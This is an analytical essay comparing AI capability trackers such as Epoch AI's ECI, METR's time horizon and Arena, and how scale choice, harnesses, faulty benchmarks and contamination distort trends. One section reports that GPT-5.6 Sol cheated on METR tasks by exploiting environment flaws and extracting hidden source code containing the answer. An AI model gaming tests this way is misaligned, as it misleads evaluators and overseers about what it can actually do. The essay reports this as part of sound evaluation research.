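A second criticism is selective testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private variants of a model on Arena and release the one that did best. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best variant this way would inflate its rating through luck alone. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%.

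Arena replied that any developer may test models before release and that it lists a score only for the model the developer makes public. New votes on that model then gradually remove the effect of a lucky test. Arena also argued that finding the variant people like best is a legitimate use of the site. Its reply answers the objection about luck fairly well, but it doesn't address the worry that developers with more attempts can fit their models more closely to voters' tastes, because those models would still score well with new voters of the same kind.

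| Tracker | What it measures | Unit | Do scores last across years? | Who runs the tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Results on dozens of benchmarks | Points, with GPT-5 at 150 | Yes, with small shifts after refits | Epoch AI, outside leaderboards and developers | No natural unit, and few suitable scores for some new models |
| METR's time horizon | Length of mainly technical tasks a model can complete | Human working time | Mostly, but a new task set changes them | METR | Too few very long tasks with measured human times |
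| Artificial Analysis index | Average score on a chosen set of tests | Points from 0 to 100 | Only within one version | Artificial Analysis | Each new version breaks the series |
| Arena | Which answers people prefer | Rating points | Partly, since voters and requests change | Visitors to the site | Preference is not correctness |

### How far the rankings agree

The next table compares METR's original estimates for nine models from 2025 with their values in an edition of Epoch AI's index that runs to December 2025.

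| Model | ECI | METR's 50% horizon (minutes) | Rank on ECI | Rank on METR's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 138 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 289 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 109 | 3 | 5 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 94 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 122 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 143.8 | 114 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 | 86 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 75 | 8 | 8 |
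| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.6 | 56 | 9 | 9 |

The rank correlation is 0.85, which is high for models released within nine months of each other. Including GPT-4 and its predecessors would raise it further, but that would be a weak test of agreement because almost any measure ranks a 2025 model above one from 2023.

The three models that rank higher on METR's measure than on the ECI all come from Anthropic, and the three that rank lower come from OpenAI and xAI. One likely reason is that METR tests mainly software work, while the ECI also covers subjects such as mathematics and science. But the individual differences are small compared with the errors. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was twice GPT-5's on the original tasks but only 1.5 times as long on the January set (320 minutes against 214), and the two intervals overlap widely.

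The trackers have also disagreed about which model was best. Early in 2026, before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, GPT-5.2 had the longest time horizon. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.2 at 152.0, two points below Gemini 3 Pro, though the intervals for these two scores overlap too.

Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, caused a much larger disagreement. It entered Arena's ranking in second place, but in Epoch AI's table it scores 132.7, below 13 models that had come out earlier. This is partly because the two trackers rated different models. Meta had given Arena an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version later placed outside Arena's top 30.

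### Converting one scale into another

If two trackers measure much the same thing, a score on one should predict the score on the other. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so ten points would mean a horizon four times as long.

The 50% horizon gives a slightly different rate, about four ECI points per doubling. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24.2 points and the horizon grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes on METR's January estimates, which is 5.9 doublings. Using four points instead of five makes little difference when comparing models with similar scores, but it matters in extrapolation. A 15-point gain means a horizon eight times as long at five points per doubling and 13 times as long at four.

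Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used such a conversion to estimate the horizon of the most powerful available models. According to Naam, he started from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and arrived at 30 to 40 hours. This is close to the working week that The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra, but the comparison is loose because one model's 50% and 80% horizons can easily differ by a factor of four.

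A rule that converts ECI to a time horizon can't account for a model's particular strengths. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same ECI, so any such rule gives them almost the same horizon, even if METR measures different ones.

### Why agreement can mislead

Epoch AI has also compared the trends and found that the best ECI scores began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures and also found an acceleration in an index of mathematics benchmarks. It found none in the fourth measure, based on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks, but there was only about a year of earlier data for detecting one.

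These four results are not independent evidence, because some of the indices share benchmarks. The mathematics index uses MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the mock competition problems, which all feed into the ECI too. If developers had trained their models on problems very similar to those in FrontierMath, both indices would have risen for the same reason. The Artificial Analysis index also shares benchmarks with the ECI, such as GPQA Diamond in version 4.0.

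Suppose two indices each average ten equally noisy tests, with five tests in common. If two models are equally good, both indices will put the same model ahead about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time if they shared no tests.

METR's time horizon and Arena's head-to-head votes are better checks on the ECI because Epoch AI did not use METR's results when it launched the index, and it excludes ratings based on such votes.

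Separate tests can share a bias. Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed an acceleration, and all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can often check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other fields. METR's November update included some work that is harder to check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

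## What does a point on the index mean?

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only differences between ECI values are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" whether it takes a model from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a model with a higher ECI is better.

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like finishing places in a race, where the runner-up may be a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal distances stand for equal differences, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. Claims about the pace of progress need an interval scale. Even on an interval scale, ratios can be meaningless. 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. The ECI's zero is arbitrary too, so a model at 150 isn't 25% more capable than one at 120.

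### What ten points buy

Benchmark scores show most concretely what a ten-point gain means. By Epoch AI's formula, a model that rises from 140 to 150 gains more than twice as many percentage points on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML. The gain on a benchmark also depends on where the model starts on the index. The table shows actual scores on two mathematics tests for three models that were about ten points apart in an early edition of Epoch AI's index.

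| Model | ECI | Mock competition problems | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| Grok-3 mini (high effort) | 140.1 | 78% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

Between the first two models, the score on the mock problems rises by 71 percentage points, while the FrontierMath score barely changes. Between the second and third, the mock score rises by only 9 percentage points and the FrontierMath score by 19. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier gains ten ECI points in a little under nine months.

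### Equal steps by definition

A ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. The odds are the expected number of successes per failure, so a score of 50% gives odds of 1 and a score of 80% gives odds of 4. The factor is constant because, under the ECI formula, each point of capability adds the benchmark's slope to the natural logarithm of the odds.

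WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so ten ECI points add 0.8 to the log-odds and multiply the odds by exp(0.8), or about 2.2. The expected scores at ECI 140, 150, 160 and 170 are 39%, 59%, 76% and 88%, so the gains in percentage points shrink even though the odds grow by the same factor each time. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, ten points multiply the odds by about eight.

Benchmark scores can't show whether multiplying the odds of a correct answer by the same factor always represents the same improvement in capability. Meta's LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-65B came out within days of each other in February 2023 and differ mainly in size. They scored 21% and 54% on GSM8K, and the early edition of the index put them 11 points apart. Under the formula, that gap is slightly larger than the one between Grok-3 mini and GPT-5. People may disagree about which gap is more impressive, and no measurement outside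 the formula can resolve the disagreement.

An invented example shows how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose five models come out a year apart and take the same test. The last column uses an assumed slope of 0.07, so each ten-point gain doubles the odds.

| Year | Score | Odds | Points on an ECI-style scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.25 | 130 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.5 | 140 |
| 3 | 50% | 1 | 150 |
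| 4 | 67% | 2 | 160 |
| 5 | 80% | 4 | 170 |

Plotted over time, the points form a straight line. The odds curve upwards because they double every year, and the percentages rise fastest in the middle and then slow down. All three columns contain the same information and put the models in the same order, yet an analyst could report steady progress from the points, acceleration from the odds or a recent slowdown from the percentages. Whether progress is "linear" therefore depends on the chosen scale.

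Changing the index's scale can alter some features of a trend's shape but not others. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another can create or remove a gradual curve. But if the yearly gain suddenly doubles at some date, the line has a corner there, and it will still have one after any smooth change of scale.

### Straight lines and exponential growth

METR's formula uses the logarithm of the time horizon where the ECI formula uses capability. Equal steps on this logarithmic scale therefore correspond to doublings of the horizon, and a straight line on it means that the horizon, in minutes, grows exponentially.

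Epoch AI gives the time horizon as an example of a measure that is not linear in ECI points. If the horizon doubles every five points, a gain of 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase. A two-hour horizon would grow to 14 hours after one year and about 97 hours after two, while ECI rose by the same 14 points each year.

The sceptical forum essay accepts benchmark data as a ranking of models but doubts the distances between them, and it argues that neither graph shows the true shape of progress. Measuring capability in minutes gives odd results. METR estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, so by this measure a single update added more than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even on the better-measured 80% horizon, the update added 40% as much as everything before it.

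According to the essay, the time people need for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. If so, a model whose ability rose steadily would have an exponentially growing time horizon. The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors when both did tasks from METR's code, so a task is a "two-hour task" only for a particular group of people.

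However, employers pay for labour by the hour, so a doubling of the time horizon, measured in minutes, may be closer to a doubling of economic value than any number of ECI points is. The essay acknowledges this but describes the link as loose. Neither scale is right for every purpose, and a straight ECI line is not evidence against exponential growth in the horizon.

### When the tests change along with the models

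A rising line on the index could reflect better models or a change in the tests. The ECI fit can separate the two only because it assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, shifted and stretched. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

This assumption is doubtful, according to the essay, because people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. In its analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of the new tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them could tilt the index towards those strengths and make progress seem faster than it would on a fixed mix of tests.

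METR's task set may have a similar join. It combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and the essay suggests that the longer ones may separate models more sharply. Steady progress would then appear to speed up once models had mastered the short tasks. Bends in the ECI and the time horizon might therefore both come from joins in their scales rather than from faster progress, though the essay describes its evidence as far from conclusive.

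Testers who link school exams for different ages into one scale find that the choice of method can make children's progress appear to speed up or slow down with age. They have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, far more than Epoch AI has benchmarks and models.

The essay considers the exact form of the S-curve a smaller problem. Replacing every ECI value with the model's rank gives numbers that correlate with the original values at about 0.97, so the broad picture hardly changes. But a correlation this high can't rule out the kind of bend people look for in the trend. Evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 also correlate with their own squares at 0.97, although the squares clearly curve upward.

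### How much one number captures

Even a perfectly spaced scale would mislead if models had several unrelated abilities. Principal component analysis is a common way to check for this. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in the data behind the ECI. Its largest weights are all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so a model that does well on one of these benchmarks tends to do well on the others. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and Epoch AI filled many gaps in the data with estimates from similar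 entries.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues avoided such gaps by running 65 models on each of 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar figure, 65.6%, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Burnell and colleagues instead fitted three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) to a small sample. The three-factor model fitted less well than social scientists usually require, and comprehension correlated with the other two factors at 0.43 and 0.51.

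A single difficult test can also be largely one-dimensional. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) covers 29 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which spans many academic fields. A question's field explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main components of the answers. A simulation with the same number of models showed that the method would have detected clearly distinct abilities, though not small differences between fields.

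*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests a reason why language models' abilities vary along fewer dimensions than human abilities usually do. The models all start by learning to predict internet text, and this shared training may dominate their results even on very different tests.

Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks, like those between trackers, look higher when the models span many years. Part of the large first component is therefore the difference between old and new models. The ECI's median rank correlation with the benchmarks it uses is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46.

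Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each separately. A ten-point gain should carry over to work that no benchmark covers if the world is deep, but if it is contingent, the gain shows only that developers have improved their models at the kinds of work that benchmarks cover.

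A benchmark of unusual tasks that no developer had trained for could help distinguish the two worlds. If scores on it followed the general component, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't easily tell which tasks would be unusual for a model.

### Equal scores, different strengths

Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data of the same shape. It gives positive weight to agentic tests, in which a model acts over many steps, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The analyst at first took a high score to describe a model that was good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics, and a colleague recognized that description as Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all from Anthropic, and the five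 lowest were all from OpenAI.

The early ECI table shows the same pattern. Twelve entries have an ECI within a point of 140 and a score on the mock competition problems. The five Claude entries average 62% on those problems and the seven others average 73%, and the three lowest scores all belong to Claude models. So two models with the same ECI can easily differ by ten percentage points or more on a particular test. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has focused on agentic coding and its models have not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

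The two anchors of the ECI lie near opposite ends of this component. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the five most Claude-like models, and GPT-5 is among the five least Claude-like. If Epoch AI added many agentic benchmarks, on which Claude models do relatively well, the anchors would probably move closer together in the underlying fit. Epoch AI would then rescale the index to put them 20 points apart again, which would also widen the gaps between other models. The size of a point therefore depends partly on the mix of benchmarks.

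### Do more dimensions predict better?

Krumdick and colleagues tested this by comparing IRT models with one and three dimensions. They used 55 AI models to learn the properties of the questions, then gave ten other models a few questions and predicted their scores on tasks they had not attempted. They repeated this with 20 random splits.

After 16 well-chosen questions, the three-dimensional version's average error was below seven percentage points, and the one-dimensional version did about as well. The three-dimensional version did better on competition mathematics but worse on a reading test. After 128 questions, it had the lower error on every task. The two versions had nearly the same error when they predicted a model's score on a task from a sample of that task's own questions. After 16 questions, the errors were 5.46 points with three dimensions and 5.39 with one. After 128, they were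 3.38 and 3.41.

These results suggest that a single number captures much of a model's performance, and that the rest of its profile becomes useful once there is enough data to estimate it. However, Krumdick and colleagues mostly used short tasks with clear answers and left reasoning models out of the main analysis. The frontier models at the top of the ECI may differ from one another in more ways than the models they analyzed. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) also uses several dimensions and combines them with each question's wording to predict results on new questions.

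A single dimension fails more clearly when people take the tests. Most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single ranking of the tests by difficulty can fit both groups. Epoch AI notes that its method measures how difficult tasks are for AI models, not for humans.

The four-axis rebuild of the ECI tries to solve this by giving each test-taker four abilities. A strong ability can make up for a weak one, and each benchmark has its own weights for the four. The researchers labelled the resulting axes after the benchmarks that defined them most clearly:

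| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists in summer 2026 |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unclear, because nobody ran these tests on recent models |

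The researchers caution that the second axis measures breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On GPQA Diamond, skilled generalists scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and experts in the field scored 81%. The best AI model scored 95%. The agentic comparison relies on only a handful of human results.

The researchers also hid individual scores and predicted them from the others. The four-dimensional version beat the one-dimensional version by about 1,000 points, with an uncertainty of 33, on a statistical measure of how well the predictions matched the hidden scores. This lead is decisive, but the comparison included human groups and puzzles that are easy for people, which a single dimension can't fit, so the result doesn't show that the ECI would predict AI models' scores much better with four dimensions.

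The names of the axes also need some caution. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that researchers using methods of this kind extract dimensions from the results and interpret them afterwards, so the data can't refute the interpretation. In a stricter test, researchers specify in advance which questions should depend on which ability, then check whether the results fit.

### Separate indices for mathematics and software

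Epoch AI also publishes narrower versions of the index, described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. For the Math ECI and the SWE ECI (software engineering), it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in that field, of which the model needs at least two. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, and less well elsewhere.

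These indices can't show whether mathematics or software has improved faster than AI in general. Suppose every new model improved twice as much in mathematics as in other fields. The mathematics benchmarks would then get steeper slopes in the general fit, because their scores would rise faster for each point of general capability. The Math ECI uses those same slopes, so it would convert the larger gains back into the usual number of points. Epoch AI also uses the same two anchors on each scale, so it warns against using the indices to compare long-term trends. They can still reveal a sudden jump by one model, or a developer whose models go from weak to strong in a field.

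Epoch AI built its Cyber ECI differently because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests. It added 34 of them, refitted the whole set with its older method, and then estimated each model's capability from the cyber scores. This lets it rate models that have no general ECI, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. But the scale still has the same two anchors, so ten points on it don't represent a fixed amount of hacking skill, just as ten points on the general index don't represent a fixed amount of intelligence.

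## What makes scores from different models and dates hard to compare?

An index treats all scores on a benchmark as the same kind of measurement, but each score depends partly on how evaluators ran the test, what they counted as a success and whether the model had already seen the questions. Some of these effects average out over many benchmarks, but others grow or shrink over the years and can change the slope of a trend line.

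### Harness and effort settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal while playing, and a model scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two harnesses and at six effort settings, which control how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
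|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and condenses the history of long games. Astra did better at the lowest setting with the Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness.

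OpenAI had already explained the effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as ARC-AGI in the ECI formula, this rise would correspond to almost seven ECI points, or about six months of progress at the recent pace. The ECI doesn't include ARC-AGI-3, but it includes other tests that need a harness, such as software engineering tests.

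OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize also wants a minimal harness that is the same for every developer, so that differences in score come from the models. Either approach can support a trend line if every model on the chart gets the same treatment. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness with Astra's 99.9% on a different one. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra's lead shrinks from 92 percentage points to 55.

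ARC Prize now labels and publishes both kinds of result. Epoch AI takes each model's best score, which makes the effort setting matter less. But if a leaderboard adopts a better harness, new models benefit from it, while old models keep their old scores unless someone retests them.

### What counts as a success

METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depends mostly on how one counts cheating. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

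| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, can understate capability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a horizon of this length. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust.

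The highest figure is more than four doublings above the lowest. At four to five ECI points per doubling, the choice of rule makes a difference of about 20 points, or well over a year of progress. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The model's ECI of 161.1, just below the record at the time, is consistent with that conclusion. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks in the ECI, so METR's rule on cheating can now affect the index.

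Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, and it solved 38% of the problems at least once, matching the record set by GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version.

### Faulty tests

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When the answer key is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong, so such errors lower every model's score but hardly affect the rankings. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post from a digital agency, reports that all models' scores rose after the correction and that rankings stayed broadly the same.

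The errors matter more for a trend. About half of the apparent 50-point jump between the old and new Tier 4 comes from correcting them. The record on the old set was 38%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new one. The errors capped scores on the old set at about 60%, so Epoch AI's adjustment raises the 38% to about 63%.

Software tests can go wrong in more ways. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and automatic tests check whether a model has fixed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One test required a function with a particular name, which the model could only guess. Another checked the fixes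 for three bugs when the description covered only one.

The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but by then the leading models were close to the highest score they could fairly reach, so the small gain doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress slowed.

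OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers counted 249.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so the leading model must have passed many broken ones. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete work, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Epoch AI's adjustment for FrontierMath, which divides the score by the share of sound tasks, wouldn't work here because dividing 80.3% by 70% gives 115%.

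### Contamination

A model may also pass a faulty test because it has memorized the answer. This can result from contamination, which occurs when training data contain a benchmark's questions or solutions. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One problem's tests required a setting that its description didn't mention, yet GPT-5.2's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

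To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the solutions and had 15 turns to try different prompts. Another model rated how much the answers revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word.

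It is harder to tell how much contamination raises scores. The 31 suspicious problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about the same amount in six months. Memorization didn't necessarily cause that gain, because earlier models may have memorized answers too. It may also have helped with easier problems, which the 6.2% leaves out. OpenAI found signs that models do better on problems they have seen, but it gives no overall estimate of the effect.

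Training a model on problems similar to those in a benchmark can also raise its score, and a search for memorised answers wouldn't detect this. Epoch AI warns that many models have trained on mathematics that may overlap with MATH Level 5. It acknowledges that the ECI can overestimate models whose developers aim for high benchmark scores.

The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Private questions can also be easier than intended. GPT-5.4 solved one FrontierMath problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about, which let it skip much of the work.

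If contamination raised every model's results on a benchmark equally, the ECI fit would give the benchmark a lower difficulty and leave the models' ECI values unchanged. Contamination would make progress look faster only if it helped newer models more. This is plausible for public benchmarks, because copies of the questions and answers spread over time.

### Developers' own figures

When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch attributed the difference to test settings but couldn't identify the exact cause, because those who report scores often don't publish their prompts.

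Epoch AI also got a different score for o3-mini on FrontierMath than the 32% OpenAI reported. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a comment in which Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, or tested the model on different problems.

After Epoch AI's correction for guessing, Claude's two GPQA Diamond scores become 53% and 40%. If GPQA Diamond were the only test and had a slope like that of ARC-AGI or WeirdML, this gap would equal about three to seven ECI points. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the effect.

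Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by running every test itself, including those in its indices for particular professions, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. In the ECI, scores reported by developers mostly affect comparisons between older models. They can distort those comparisons if some developers used more favourable settings than others.

Outside testers aren't always fully independent either. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it also says readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

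### Gaps in the early data

Few scores link early models to recent ones, which makes the early values uncertain. In an edition of the ECI that runs to December 2025, Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. The average gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which came out 2.4 years later, was about 15 points a year if GPT-4's true value was near the bottom of that interval, and about 7 if it was near the top. In the September 2026 edition, the interval for GPT-4 is about half as wide, and the same calculation gives 8 to 12 points a year.

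Models away from the frontier have even fewer scores, because Epoch AI tests leading models first. The early edition gave Llama 3-70B, a Meta model from April 2024, an interval from 94 to 125. By September 2026, the interval had narrowed to from 117 to 126, and the model's value had risen by more than three points.

Missing data can also hide a record score. The early edition has no value for GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, so it ranks Gemini 3 Pro as the best model of that year. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-5.2 Pro is two points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. A trend fitted to the newest models can therefore change once evaluators finish testing them.

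### Which benchmarks count

About 18 of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI appear, from their names, to test mathematics, programming or machine-learning work, including eight of the 13 that Epoch AI runs itself. The 14 benchmarks with scores from developers mostly test reading, common sense or general knowledge, and GSM8K is the only mathematics test among them. Older models' ECI scores therefore depend largely on language tasks, while newer models' scores depend more on mathematics and code.

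The fit puts all these tests on one scale, but it can't show how fast models would have improved on a different mix of tests. If models have improved fastest on problems whose answers a computer can check, an index with more tests of writing or office work would have risen more slowly.

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. The last two criteria may favour tests on which scores will soon rise, because developers pay attention to widely used tests and unsaturated tests leave room for improvement.

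Adding more benchmarks of the same kinds seems to make little difference. Eleven models were record models in both editions of the ECI, excluding GPT-5, which is an anchor. Epoch AI added benchmarks between the editions, but none of the eleven scores changed by more than 1.3 points. Testing the effect of a different mix would mean dropping whole categories of benchmarks and refitting the index. Soon after launching the ECI, Epoch AI's staff said they planned to let users choose their own set of benchmarks.

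### Versions and release dates

A trend line also depends on the date of each model, and developers often release several versions under one name. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro appears once in Epoch AI's early edition, with a value of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 lists two versions, the May one with a value of 127.2 and one from 24 September 2024 with 132.7. The early edition therefore seems to list results mainly from the September version under the May date.

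Comparing the two tables shows how this changes the list of record models.

| Release | Records in the early edition | Records in the September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (125.8) | GPT-4 (126.2) |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (126.6) | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.3) | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (128.3), then Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.3) | GPT-4o (128.8) |
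| June 2024 | – | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) |
| September 2024 | o1-mini (136.4) | o1-mini (136.6) |
| December 2024 | o1 (142.3) | o1 (142.7) |

In the early edition, Gemini 1.5 Pro sets a record in May and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never does. In the later edition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet holds the record from June until o1-mini arrives on 12 September. The better version of Gemini 1.5 Pro comes out twelve days later, too late to set a record. From then until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same models set records in both editions.

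This one change makes a large difference to the measured trend before reasoning models. From GPT-4 to the last record before o1-mini, the frontier rose by about 5.5 points a year in the early edition but only 3 points a year in the later one. The jump to o1-mini was 4.1 points in the early edition and 6.6 in the later one. With the later dates, progress looks slower before September 2024 and the arrival of reasoning models looks more abrupt. The early dates may also have made the bend in Epoch AI's trend line appear too soon.

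Other dates also changed. The early edition dated Mistral 7B, a small French model, to May 2024, while the later one lists its first version under September 2023. The record-setting version of Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from 9 April to 31 March 2025. Epoch AI now keeps versions with different release dates separate, which should prevent most such errors.

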